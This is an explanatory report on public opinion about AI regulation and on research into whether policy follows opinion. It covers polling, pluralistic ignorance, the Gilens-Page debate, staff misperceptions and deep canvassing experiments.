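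Nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that the technology was safe. Even if the adults who wanted heavy regulation overlapped as little as possible with those who expected minimal safeguards, more than one in five must have belonged to both groups.

Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain the pessimism. The pollsters tested respondents on what AI could already do, and 86% of high scorers expected expert-level AI, compared with 59% of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to support stronger regulation.

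The way the questions were asked may have influenced both results. Respondents read a description that named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as already working on expert-level AI, which probably made it seem more likely to happen. They also rated each approach to development separately, so they could support several at once. Two of the three most popular approaches were regulating AI like medicines and regulating it much more lightly, like software. The "nearly three quarters" therefore includes people who would have accepted weaker regulation.

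People's expectations about an outcome are different from their beliefs about the public's influence over it, so the gap between what they want and what they expect does not measure powerlessness. Suppose someone thinks that strong safeguards have a 0.20 chance without public pressure and a 0.45 chance with it. They expect weak safeguards in both cases, but they also think the public has an influence of 0.25, nearly as much as the president had in Dahl's tax example. Another person may confidently expect strong safeguards because they trust officials to introduce them whatever the public does, which implies an influence of zero. To tell these two people apart, a pollster would have to ask how much difference public pressure would make.

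When Blue Rose asked about energy, 66% said it was true that AI and data centres would continue to grow "no matter what", so government needed to invest in more energy. This question has a similar problem, because someone who wanted more power stations could agree without thinking that growth was inevitable.

### Who gives an opinion at all

Polls can also hide a sense of powerlessness, because some people who feel that their views don't count answer "don't know". Binst, Bircan and Smets (2025) studied this in *A Bourdieusian theory on communicating an opinion about AI governance*, using the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. In their main sample of 27,382 people interviewed in 2019, between 7% and 12% answered "don't know" to each of four questions about AI. The rate was highest for the most abstract question, which asked how to make sure that companies develop AI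 ethically.

The survey used a standard measure of external efficacy, asking people whether they agreed that "my voice counts" in their country and in the EU. As a rough measure of internal efficacy, it used a statement about understanding what is going on in today's world. People with more of either kind of efficacy were more likely to give an opinion on AI, as were men, people with more education, and people with higher-status jobs.

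The differences between occupations were large. On the ethics question, the researchers' model gave a well-educated male professional in his late twenties or early thirties, with no money troubles, a 1.6% chance of answering "don't know". An otherwise identical farmer or fisherman had a 6.9% chance, more than four times as high. Once the model also included efficacy, internet use and the class people felt they belonged to, the farmer was only about three times as likely to give no opinion. Feelings of efficacy may therefore explain part of the difference between social groups. This would fit the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's theory that people with high status feel more entitled to an opinion and that others expect them to have one.

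Some people say "don't know" to many questions, perhaps because they are tired of the interview, and this could explain some of the pattern. The strongest predictor of "don't know" on AI was usually "don't know" on the other questions, including those about efficacy. The data also predate ChatGPT. In the US, the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, though 16% still weren't sure whether AI was advancing too quickly.

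Missing answers on this scale would not overturn the large majorities in recent polls, but larger losses are more serious. If 12% of people give no answer and 70% of the rest support a rule, total support is between 62% and 74%. Binst and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of attitudes to AI in which researchers dropped everyone with a missing answer, cutting the sample from 27,901 people to 16,672. The 40% they dropped probably included many of the people who felt least able to influence policy.

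### Misjudging the majority on climate policy

A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. Widespread error in these beliefs is called pluralistic ignorance, and US opinion on climate policy is a striking example. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 US adults in spring 2021 to guess what percentage of Americans supported each of four climate policies, and what percentage were at least somewhat worried about climate change.

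They compared the guesses with polls that Yale researchers had run through the same survey firm. The policy descriptions were identical, so attractive wording should have raised both the guesses and the real support.

| Policy or opinion | Actual share of Americans | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Generating solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| A carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with equal cuts in other taxes | 67% | 37% |
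| A Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |

The gap was smaller for a rule requiring fully renewable electricity by 2035, which 66% supported. On every question, between 79% and 88% of people underestimated support. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but the average American believed almost the opposite. Both Democrats and Republicans guessed too low, although Democrats' guesses were 5 to 12 points higher. People with doctorates were nearly as far off as people who had left school without a diploma, and respondents estimated opinion in their own state no more accurately than in the country as a whole.

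People in other countries make this error too, though it may be smaller there. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* found that people in 11 countries underestimated how many of their compatriots held pro-climate views, by between 7.5% in Indonesia and 20.8% in Brazil. These figures are not directly comparable with the largest American errors, which were about policies rather than beliefs.

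Sparkman and colleagues worry that people who wrongly think they are in a minority will keep quiet, which makes their opinion look even rarer. Politicians' staff can make the same kind of mistake about opinion in their districts.

### Why the guesses are too low

One possible cause is that people assume others think as they do. This would explain why opponents of climate policy underestimate support for it, but supporters should then overestimate it, and they don't. A related idea is that people mostly know others who agree with them. Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*, tested it with a model of a social network in which each person guesses national support by averaging their own view and those of their contacts:

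guess = (own view + number of contacts who support the policy) ÷ (1 + number of contacts)

Suppose two thirds of the country supports a policy, and each person estimates national support by averaging their own view with those of nine people they know, counting support as 1 and opposition as 0. A supporter whose contacts mirror the country knows six supporters and guesses 70%. To guess 40%, the supporter would have to know only three supporters and six opponents, and few people deliberately surround themselves with those who disagree with them. In the two versions of the model, only about 6% and 3% of the possible settings produced an error as large as the real one.

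Another explanation is that people who are unsure of a percentage move their guess towards a figure they already had in mind, often 50%. Landgren and colleagues express this in odds, which are the number of supporters for each opponent:

guessed odds = (prior odds)^(1−γ) × (observed odds)^γ

Here the prior odds are what a person assumed beforehand, the observed odds are what they see around them, and γ is how much they rely on what they see, from 0 (hardly at all) to 1 (entirely). Suppose someone assumed an even split, sees two supporters for every opponent, and gives the assumption and the observation equal weight, so that γ is 0.5. They would guess odds of the square root of 2, or about 1.4 to 1, which is 59% support. That is lower than the true 67%, but still a majority.

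A drift towards 50% can therefore explain why people guess too low, but it can't explain why the average guess is below 50%. To reach 40%, the same person would have to start by assuming that only about 18% supported the policy. People may well start with an assumption that low, perhaps because they remember when the policies were less popular. But Landgren and colleagues point out that it would be circular to infer the assumption from the wrong guess and then use it to explain the guess.

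Newer surveys show that guesses do drift somewhat toward the middle. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes research in which Kevin Tiede and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people in Germany and the US about eight climate policies and a range of personal habits. Respondents underestimated the popular ones and overestimated the unpopular ones, as they would if they were simply bad at estimating percentages. Many guesses in Sparkman's data clustered around 50%, which hints at the same thing. But others clustered around 25%, so a sizeable group seems to have believed that supporters were a small minority.

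News coverage could lead people to underestimate support for climate policy if it gives opponents too much attention. When Landgren and colleagues moved a small number of opponents into the best-connected positions in their network, both supporters and opponents underestimated support, opponents by more, as in the real survey. But an earlier study of television by some of the same researchers found no clear overall tilt against climate policy. CNN's coverage was overwhelmingly positive and Fox News's was overwhelmingly critical. In Sparkman's survey, Fox viewers' estimates were further off than other people's, but the regular audiences of every type of outlet were wrong by around 25 to 30 points.

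None of these explanations accounts for the whole error. Landgren and colleagues tested their model against only one survey, Sparkman's. If its respondents were unusually far off, weaker causes might be enough to explain the typical error.

### Whether correcting the error leads to action

If people stay silent because they feel outnumbered, campaigners could encourage them by publicising the true figures. Tiede's group tested a version of this. They told some participants that 68% of people were willing to give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, told others that only 4% had done so, and told a third group nothing. The participants who heard the 68% figure became more willing to give, but when all participants could then donate, donations did not clearly differ between the three groups.

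The experiment may have missed a small effect. In an earlier survey by the same group, 37% of people said they would donate but just 4% did, and when so few people donate, even a useful increase is hard to detect. Tiede also told Milligan that more people might have given with more time to decide and a choice of charity. But the 11-country study also found that information about the real level of agreement was "largely ineffective". People became slightly more willing to express their opinion, but that increase could have been due to chance.

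Giving away 1% of household income is a lot to ask, and it is a private act. Attending a council meeting is easier and depends more on whether others will be there, so news that many people agree might increase attendance more than it increases giving. But the news could also discourage people from acting. If 599 people have already promised to write to the undecided senator in the earlier example, the next person has less reason to write.

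### Whether people misjudge opinion on AI

Blue Rose's poll partly tests whether Americans make the same mistake about AI. Respondents gave their own view on building AI data centres close to where people live, and then said how much they thought their community and neighbours would support data centres nearby.

| | Own view | Expected view of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 16%, plus 8% who would support one only away from their own community | 27% |
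| Oppose | 52% | 50% |
| Not sure | 24% | Not reported |

The 52% and the 50% measure different things, so their closeness is not evidence that people judge their neighbours accurately. The 50% is the share of respondents who thought their neighbours would oppose a data centre, not an estimate of the share of neighbours who would. If every community had the same mix of opinion, with opponents clearly outnumbering supporters, a perfectly informed respondent in any of them would say that the neighbours were opposed, and the correct figure would be 100%. Real communities differ, and in some of them most people may welcome a data centre, so the correct figure is somewhere below 100%, but the poll can't show how far below.

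The questions also covered different proposals, since the first was about AI data centres near people's homes in general and the second was about data centres near the respondent. The 8% who supported construction elsewhere but not near their own community should count as opponents of a local data centre, which raises opposition to 60%. Counted this way, respondents thought their neighbours were keener on a local data centre than they were themselves, since 27% expected their neighbours to support one but only 16% supported one themselves. This may be a sign of pluralistic ignorance, but some of the difference could come from the change in wording.

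A better test would copy Sparkman's method. Researchers would ask a national sample whether they support a particular AI law and what percentage of Americans they think support it, then compare the average guess with the real figure. The two main explanations predict different results. Labow reported that about 80% of Americans think it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. If people were merely unsure and averaged the support they saw with an assumed even split, they would guess about 67% and still know that they were in the majority. If they misjudged public support for AI control as badly as they misjudge support for climate policy, the average guess would be below half.

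## Statistical studies of whether policy follows public opinion

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but polls can't show whether governments usually do what most people want. Political scientists have studied this by collecting old poll questions about proposed policies and checking what happened to each proposal. The questions covered subjects such as taxes, trade, defence and abortion, so the results are only an indirect guide to what will happen with AI.

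*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) summarises early research by Alan Monroe, by Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, and by Robert Erikson, Michael MacKuen and James Stimson. This research found that US federal policy matched the majority's view about two thirds of the time, and that when opinion changed, policy moved in the same direction about two thirds of the time. Policy also tended to become more liberal or conservative when the public did.

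But these studies didn't account for what wealthy people and interest groups wanted. If politicians follow the wealthy, and the wealthy usually agree with everyone else, policy will match public opinion even if most people have no influence.

### What Gilens and Page did

Martin Gilens and a team of assistants collected 1,779 questions from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002, all about whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. The team then searched news reports, government data and academic papers to see whether each change happened within four years.

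For each question, Gilens estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. Gilens and Page used the 50th percentile to represent average citizens and the 90th to represent economic elites. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries, and combined them into one number for each proposal:

alignment = ln(strongly for + ½ × somewhat for + 1) − ln(strongly against + ½ × somewhat against + 1)

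The logarithms (ln) make each extra group count for less than the one before. If nobody supports a proposal, the first strong opponent lowers the score by 0.69, but the sixth by only 0.15.

Gilens and Page then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how closely an outcome is related to one factor while holding others constant. The estimate, called a coefficient, is zero when there is no relationship. They tested each group's preferences separately, then all three together.

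| Whose preferences | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (50th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seemed to matter a lot when tested alone, but hardly at all once the model included affluent citizens and interest groups. If those two groups were neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens supported it. By contrast, the chance rose from 18% when a fifth of affluent citizens were in favour to 45% when four fifths were. It rose from 16% when five interest groups strongly opposed a proposal and none supported it to 47% when groups were strongly in favour.

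Interest groups did not make up for average citizens' lack of influence, because the groups' positions were almost unrelated to what average citizens wanted. Business groups had a larger combined effect than mass-membership groups such as unions, mainly because about twice as many of them were active on each issue. An individual business group was about as influential as an individual mass-membership group. That result is more hopeful for campaigners on AI than the main finding, since it suggests that new membership organisations could have some effect.

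The three factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page suggest that their measures of elites and interest groups were too crude, or that policy depends on many things specific to each issue. Either way, knowing what all three groups want is not enough to predict confidently whether a particular bill will pass.

### Why agreement makes influence hard to measure

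Average and affluent Americans usually want the same things. Across the 1,779 questions, the correlation between their levels of support was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. An invented example shows why this is a problem. Suppose a government considers 100 proposals, and the middle class and the affluent agree on 90 of them. The government always does what both want when they agree, but it might settle the other ten in any of three ways.

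| How the government settles the ten disputes | Affluent get their way | Middle class get their way |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the affluent | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Always follows the middle class | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Tosses a coin | About 95 of 100 | About 95 of 100 |

In the first row, the middle class get what they want 90% of the time without having any influence when they disagree with the affluent. A researcher can tell whom the government follows only from the ten disputes, which are a small sample. If the government decided each dispute by tossing a coin, the affluent would still win at least seven of the ten about 17% of the time, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the government favoured them.

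Regression can also use differences in degree, such as when 60% of one group and 80% of the other support a proposal. These are harder to measure accurately, because a slanted question can raise support in both groups at once and make them look more alike than they are. Gilens and Page estimated the size of this shared error by comparing similar questions that pollsters had asked in the same year. Removing the error lowered the correlation between the groups' preferences from 0.94 to 0.78. They needed this correction because an ordinary regression on the uncorrected figures gave implausible results.

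### Who wins when the groups disagree

Bashir (2015) reexamined Gilens and Page's data and found only 185 questions on which average and affluent citizens were on opposite sides. The two groups agreed on the other questions, about 90% of the total. When they disagreed, average citizens got the outcome they wanted 47% of the time and the affluent 53%. This contradicts Gilens and Page's statement that average citizens "generally lose" when they disagree with the affluent.

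The count is less reassuring than it looks, because doing nothing is the most common outcome. Only 588 of the 1,779 proposals, or 33%, led to a full change in policy. A group that opposed every disputed proposal would therefore win about two thirds of the time without any influence. Average citizens did oppose change more often than the affluent when they disagreed. If they did so in 60% of the disputes, say, and a third of all proposals passed regardless of anyone's views, they would win about 53% of the time:

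(0.60 × 0.67) + (0.40 × 0.33) = 0.53

The actual figure of 47% is somewhat lower, which suggests that the affluent had an advantage. But with 185 cases, chance alone could move the figure by about seven points in either direction. The cases also overlap, since pollsters often asked about the same policy more than once. At least nine questions in the full dataset were about the North American Free Trade Agreement, and each counts as a separate victory for the affluent.

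Taking interest groups into account makes little difference to the comparison between affluent and average citizens. The affluent got their way 32% of the time when average citizens and interest groups both opposed them, and average citizens got their way 30% of the time when the affluent and interest groups both opposed them.

Bashir also used computer simulations to argue that the regression could easily miss real influence. In them, average citizens had about half as much influence as the affluent, but the regression showed almost none in more than 20% of trials. This argument is much weaker than the count. The simulation turned a continuous outcome into a yes-or-no one, which reduced the influence built into the data, and then discarded about 95% of the datasets. The ones it kept had unusually weak links between average citizens' views and policy. Without those two steps, the regression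 misses the influence less than 1% of the time.

### Democracy by coincidence

Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, raised a different objection in his 2015 paper *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*. He argued that the middle class and the affluent usually rank policies in a similar order, even when they support a policy to different degrees, so that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent.

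Enns argued that the middle class don't rebel because they usually get the policies they want. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that this is not enough, because people who get what they want only because someone more powerful agrees with them have no protection when that person's interests change. He also criticised the shape of the curve that Enns had fitted to the data. Enns responded in *Reconsidering the Middle* that the curve came from Gilens's own analysis.

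Enns and Gilens were partly answering different questions. Enns asked whether policy matches public opinion, while Gilens asked whether public opinion influences policy. Both can be right if the public usually gets the policies it wants but could not force politicians to adopt them. On AI, the difference would matter most if the public and the affluent came to disagree, for example because the affluent owned shares in AI companies while other people lost jobs.

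### The same figures with two explanations

Enns later made a more serious criticism in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research* (2026), which re-examined a method from Gilens's earlier work. To separate the influence of rich and poor, Gilens had kept only the 723 questions on which support at the 10th and 90th income percentiles differed by more than ten points. On those questions, policy seemed to follow the preferences of the affluent but not those of the poor.

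Enns argues that this result comes from Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each of two groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. To see how this could happen, suppose there are four equally common kinds of proposal.

| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 30% |
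| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 40% |

When all four rows are taken together, the poor seem to have no influence. The chance of adoption averages 30% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of them support a proposal. (The two rows at 50% have chances of 20% and 40%.) But within each group of proposals, those the poor like more than the affluent do and those the affluent like more, a rise of 20 points in the poor's support goes with a rise of ten points in the chance of adoption.

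One explanation is that politicians listen to both groups equally, but proposals the affluent like more have a ten-point advantage for some other reason, such as support from industry lobbyists or billionaires. Another is that politicians listen only to the affluent, and the chance of adoption is half the affluent's support plus five points. Both explanations fit every row of the table exactly, so these four rows cannot show which is right.

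Enns simulated a world in which rich and poor had equal influence and found that Gilens's method would wrongly indicate almost none for the poor. In the real data, adjusting for which group liked a proposal more raised the coefficient for the poor from 0.02 to 0.33 and lowered the one for the affluent from 0.46 to 0.31. Enns then simulated a world in which only the affluent had influence. After a correction for Simpson's paradox, the method wrongly indicated that the poor had influence too. He concludes that Gilens's data can't show whether policy responds to one income group, the other or both.

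Gilens and Page's 2014 regression kept questions with small gaps, so Simpson's paradox does not affect it in the same way. Enns objects that its results depend heavily on the correction for shared error, which he thinks is too large.

The method of keeping only the questions with large gaps also produces implausible results when applied to other groups. Researchers who used it to compare men and women found that policy had no relationship, or even a negative one, with what women wanted. Enns found that it would also imply that federal policy ignored both Democrats and independents for two decades. A problem with the method seems much more likely than politicians ignoring women whose votes they needed.

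Enns instead treated the public as one group. Policy then followed public opinion about as closely as it followed the positions of interest groups, with coefficients of 2.95 and 2.66. This is good evidence against the idea that interest groups alone decide policy. But support among the whole public and support among the affluent were correlated at 0.95, so a government that responded only to the affluent would also seem to respond to the public.

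The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much any of this should change people's view of American politics. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, Gelman (2026) suggests that most people never took "politicians listen to rich people" to mean that nobody else has any influence. Enns replied that many people did take it literally, and that if it were true, the public could do nothing. His results leave open the possibility that taking part in politics works, but they do not show, and he does not claim, that everyone has equal influence.

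Neither side measured the influence of the very rich. Enns notes that a household at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page argue that the views of such people are still a useful guide to those of richer people. In a 2011 survey, the preferences of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10%, and at 0.69 with those of the average person. But even if their opinions are similar, a teacher can't fund a political committee the way the head of an AI company can, so the dispute over the 90th percentile reveals little about the influence of AI executives.

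### Evidence from US states and Europe

Other US studies have used legislators' votes instead of policy outcomes. According to Enns, Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of the poorest and richest neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals. They did not find that poorer people had less representation. This design avoids one weakness of polls because residents cast real votes, but it can't detect influence over which proposals reach a vote.

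Enns also cites studies that found policy responds similarly to different income groups, including Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), and studies that found US policy reflects public preferences, including Caughey and Warshaw's 2022 work. But responsiveness doesn't guarantee that people get the policies they want, as Lax and Phillips found in the states.

In Europe, researchers have also reached different conclusions. Wouter Schakel, who studied the Netherlands, and Ruben Mathisen, who studied Norway, followed Gilens's approach and found that the affluent had much more influence than everyone else. Both countries rely much less on private money in elections than the US does, so campaign donations probably don't fully explain the difference. But if Enns is right about the method, its results are as hard to interpret in Europe as in the US. Other researchers, including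 Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen, have found smaller or more variable differences in influence. In some of the studies that Enns reviews, the result depends on the policy or the party in power, and policy is sometimes closer to what middle-income or even poor people want.

### Politicians and staff who misjudge the public

Politicians who want to follow public opinion can fail because they don't know what it is. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) tested this in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* by surveying the most senior policy staff in Congress, who advise members on how to vote. They sent invitations in August 2016, and 101 people from 91 offices replied. More than 80% said constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to the advice they gave.

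In the survey, the researchers asked the staff to guess what percentage of people in their state or district supported each of five policies. They then compared the guesses with estimates from large public surveys, adjusted to fit each area's population.

| Policy | Actual support, from the lowest district or state to the highest | How staff misjudged it |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on gun sales | 73% to 95% | 91% of staff guessed too low |
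| Limits on carbon dioxide emissions | 50% to 82% | 78% guessed too low |
| A higher minimum wage | 57% to 90% | Nearly all Republican staff guessed too low |
| Spending on infrastructure | 72% to 86% | Nearly all Republican staff guessed too low |
| Repeal of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law | 39% to 69% | All Democratic staff guessed too low, and nearly all Republican staff too high |

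These errors were too large to be explained by inaccuracy in the estimates of public opinion. On carbon dioxide, an earlier test had found those estimates accurate to within about seven percentage points, but 72% of the staff who answered were off by more than that. Their guesses also poorly matched the views of their own party's voters, so they were not simply thinking of those voters.

Staff of members facing close races were generally no more accurate about constituents' opinions than staff of members in safe seats. Staff were less accurate when their own opinions differed from their constituents', or when they had more contact with businesses and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership groups. This contact may have misled them, or offices that already misjudged the public may have chosen to meet those groups.

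Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used two survey experiments to study the role of interest groups. In one, staff were more likely to think a message represented their constituents' opinions if it came from a business than if it came from ordinary constituents. The other was a list experiment, which lets people admit to something embarrassing without saying so directly. Everyone saw a list of statements and said only how many were true of them, but a random half saw one extra statement, that they had changed their opinion of a bill after a group donated to their member's campaign. That half's average count was about 0.45 higher, which suggests that the extra statement was true of about 45% of staff. Each half had so few people that the true figure could be very different.

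Only 9.6% of the staff invited took part, and 54% of those who did worked for Democrats, compared with 43% of all senior staff. Offices that replied were otherwise similar to those that didn't. The survey did not measure whether the mistakes changed any votes.

Elected politicians also misjudge public opinion. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in 2018 that state politicians from both US parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. *Conservative bias in perceptions of public opinion among citizens* (Fornaro, 2025) reports that Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues found the same tendency outside the US in 2023. One possible cause is that conservative voters contact their representatives more often. Another is that politicians assume the public agrees with them, but this can't explain why liberal politicians also overestimate how conservative voters are.

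Ordinary people may make the same error. Fornaro asked 1,536 US adults in February 2023 about abortion in seven situations and found that they underestimated public support for access to it in most of them. The errors were fairly small. On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly support), actual support for abortion when a woman is unmarried averaged 0.11, while the average guess was −0.07, so people thought the public was slightly opposed when it was slightly in favor. People who called themselves "pro-life" were the least accurate.

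These findings fit the evidence on climate policy. If supporters wrongly think they are outnumbered and keep quiet, politicians may come to believe it too. A well-run local poll could correct a politician's view even if public opinion stayed the same.

It is less clear which way politicians would misjudge opinion on AI. Four of the five policies in the congressional survey, all except infrastructure spending, were much more popular with one party's politicians than the other's, but AI regulation has supporters in both parties. Staff who know little about their constituents' views on AI may rely more on whoever contacts them, and AI companies have strong reasons to contact them. Researchers could find out by asking congressional staff and state legislators what share of their constituents support a specific AI rule, then comparing the answers with polls in the same districts. They should also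 ask the officials for their own opinions, to distinguish those who misjudge voters from those who know what voters want but disagree.

### Public opinion and enacted law on AI

In a survey of 1,330 adult US citizens in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much, according to *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) said "too little", as did 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country.

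The centre repeated the question in June and July, mostly with the same people. The share who said "too little" rose to 68%, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

Congress has done much less than these respondents seem to want, and none of the AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September. States have passed AI laws, but in December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to challenge such laws in court. That order moved federal policy away from what most people say they want, at least for those who would be happy with state rules.

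The Annenberg question specifies neither a level of government nor a policy. Someone in a state with strict AI laws could still answer "too little" because Congress had not acted. When the centre asked who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government, 15% the states, and 33% weren't sure. A parent who wants limits on chatbots for children and an engineer who wants safety tests for the most advanced models would also both answer "too little", but there might be no single bill that would satisfy them both.

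For now, this looks like a lack of congruence between public opinion and federal law, but it is weak evidence that citizens lack influence. Most popular proposals fail in the US. In Gilens and Page's data, policy changes that a narrow majority supported happened within four years about 30% of the time, and those with 80% support about 43% of the time. The affluent also failed to get many of the changes they wanted. The US system gives opponents of a bill many chances to stop it, whoever supports it.

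A rough calculation shows how little one failure can prove. Suppose a popular AI bill would have a 43% chance of passing within four years if the public had influence, and a 30% chance if it had none. The chance of failure is then 57% in the first case and 70% in the second. Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely should, after seeing the bill fail, raise the probability that the public has no influence from 50% to about 55%:

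0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.57) = 0.55

In 2026 it would be too early to expect even that small change. Gilens and Page allowed four years for a policy to change, so by their standard it would not be clear until 2030 whether policy had followed the opinions measured in the Annenberg survey. Legislators also have less reason to act quickly when AI is a low priority for voters, as it was before the 2026 midterms.

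The parties' positions on AI are still less fixed than their positions on older issues. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, the largest share for any of the eight. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was also the smallest, though it was still 65 points. Either party could gain by taking up the issue, or the two could divide over it, as they have over climate change. Legislators may want to see which happens before they take a position.

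Data centres offer a better early test of whether policy follows opinion, because opinion on them has changed. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition to building new ones in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys, and support fell from 21% to 14%. These changes are too large to be due to chance. Researchers could check whether officials became more likely to refuse permits in the places where opposition grew most. They would need to rule out other causes, such as higher electricity prices, which could turn both residents and officials against data centres without either influencing the other.

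## Experiments on conversation and persuasion

If policy follows public opinion even loosely, people who want different rules for AI could start by changing other people's minds. Researchers have tested how well this works in dozens of field experiments. Most political contact from strangers changes very little, but some conversations have produced small changes that lasted for months.

### How deep canvassing works

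Canvassers go door to door for a campaign. Usually they give a few arguments and leave. In deep canvassing, they spend about ten minutes exchanging personal stories with the voter and do not criticise anything the voter says. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe how this worked in a campaign about immigrants living in the US without permission:

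1. The canvasser asks what the voter thinks of a policy and what they see as the considerations on each side.
2. The canvasser tells a story about an immigrant they know, or about themselves if they are one.
3. The canvasser asks about a time when the voter badly needed compassion and someone showed it.
4. The canvasser asks questions that let the voter work out what the stories imply for the policy.
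5. The canvasser corrects common misconceptions and explains their own support for the policy.
6. The canvasser asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why.

The method is based on the idea that people resist arguments partly because admitting a mistake is embarrassing. A story is also harder to dispute than an argument, which people can easily answer with another argument.

### What deep canvassing achieved

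The first famous result on this kind of canvassing was unreliable. In 2014 a paper in *Science* reported that a short conversation could have a lasting effect on opinions about gay marriage. The paper's first author later admitted to falsifying some of the details, and the paper was withdrawn within months, according to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016). The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found the problems while trying to repeat the study.

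In 2016 the two published their own experiment, on prejudice against transgender people in Miami. They recruited 1,825 voters for a series of online surveys that appeared unrelated to the canvassing, then randomly assigned half to a deep canvassing conversation and half to a conversation about recycling. Of these voters, 501 came to the door. Because canvassers visited both groups, the researchers could compare the people who answered the door in each.

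The people whom canvassers had approached about transgender issues were still more accepting of transgender people than the comparison group three months later. Support for a law against discrimination did not differ between the groups until the third survey, six weeks after the visits, when Broockman and Kalla added a definition of "transgender" to the question. The difference remained after both groups saw an opposing campaign advertisement, which temporarily lowered support in both.

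Kalla and Broockman followed this with three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers reached 6,869 voters. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary:

effect = (average in the canvassed group − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.08 moves someone from the middle to above 53% of people, and an effect of 0.16 moves them above 56%.

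| Conversation | Effect on attitudes | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami, 2016 | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Immigrants, with personal stories | 0.08 | 3 to 6 months |
| Immigrants, same arguments without the stories | 0.02 (could be chance) | 3 to 6 months |
| Transgender people, with personal stories and a video | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, with the video story only | 0.08 | 1 month |
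| Transgender people, by phone | 0.04 | 1 month |

These figures include people who opened the door or picked up the phone but then refused to talk. Among those who began the conversation, the effects were larger, up to 0.22 in Miami.

The two versions of the immigration conversation are the best evidence that the stories matter, since the version with only arguments had no detectable effect. The version with stories also took longer, an average of 11 minutes compared with 5, so the extra time might have made the difference. But in the second experiment, a conversation of about 8 minutes worked roughly as well as one of more than 10.

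The practical effect was modest. On average, the share of people who strongly supported a given pro-immigrant policy rose from 29% to 33%. The share who supported it at all rose by 2.2 percentage points, which might be due to chance. If that increase was real, canvassers had to reach about 45 people to gain one supporter for a policy.

Later studies found that persuasion through conversation does not always work or last. Brock‐Petroshius and Gilens, in *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti‐Carceral Attitudes?* (2025), found that conversations about sending fewer people to jail increased support one week later, but the effect did not hold up well after people heard an opposing message, or after six months. Broockman and Kalla themselves found no effect in an experiment on abortion, according to the North Carolina newspaper INDY Week.

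Researchers have also tried replacing the canvasser with a chatbot. In *Deep canvassing using AI*, 1,111 US adults talked with an AI system about either immigration or a neutral subject. The immigration conversation initially raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.15 standard deviations. Five weeks later, 30–40% of the effects remained, or about 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to the effect of Kalla and Broockman's phone calls. Chatbots could hold far more conversations than volunteers, and both AI companies and their critics could use them.

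Most of these experiments tried to make people less hostile to a group. Campaigners on AI usually want support for policies instead, such as safety tests or limits on what companies can do, and compassion for a stranger may not increase that support. A canvasser could tell a story about losing work to software, but we can't infer from the results on immigration whether it would persuade anyone.

Campaign finance is a closer comparison, because it also concerns the political power of the rich. Panagopoulos and Krasno (2026) studied canvassers who argued against reforming it. The visits may have strengthened support for reform instead, and they clearly made people care more about the issue, even four to seven months later. If the same is true of AI, a failed attempt to persuade people could still make them care more about it, and might help the other side.

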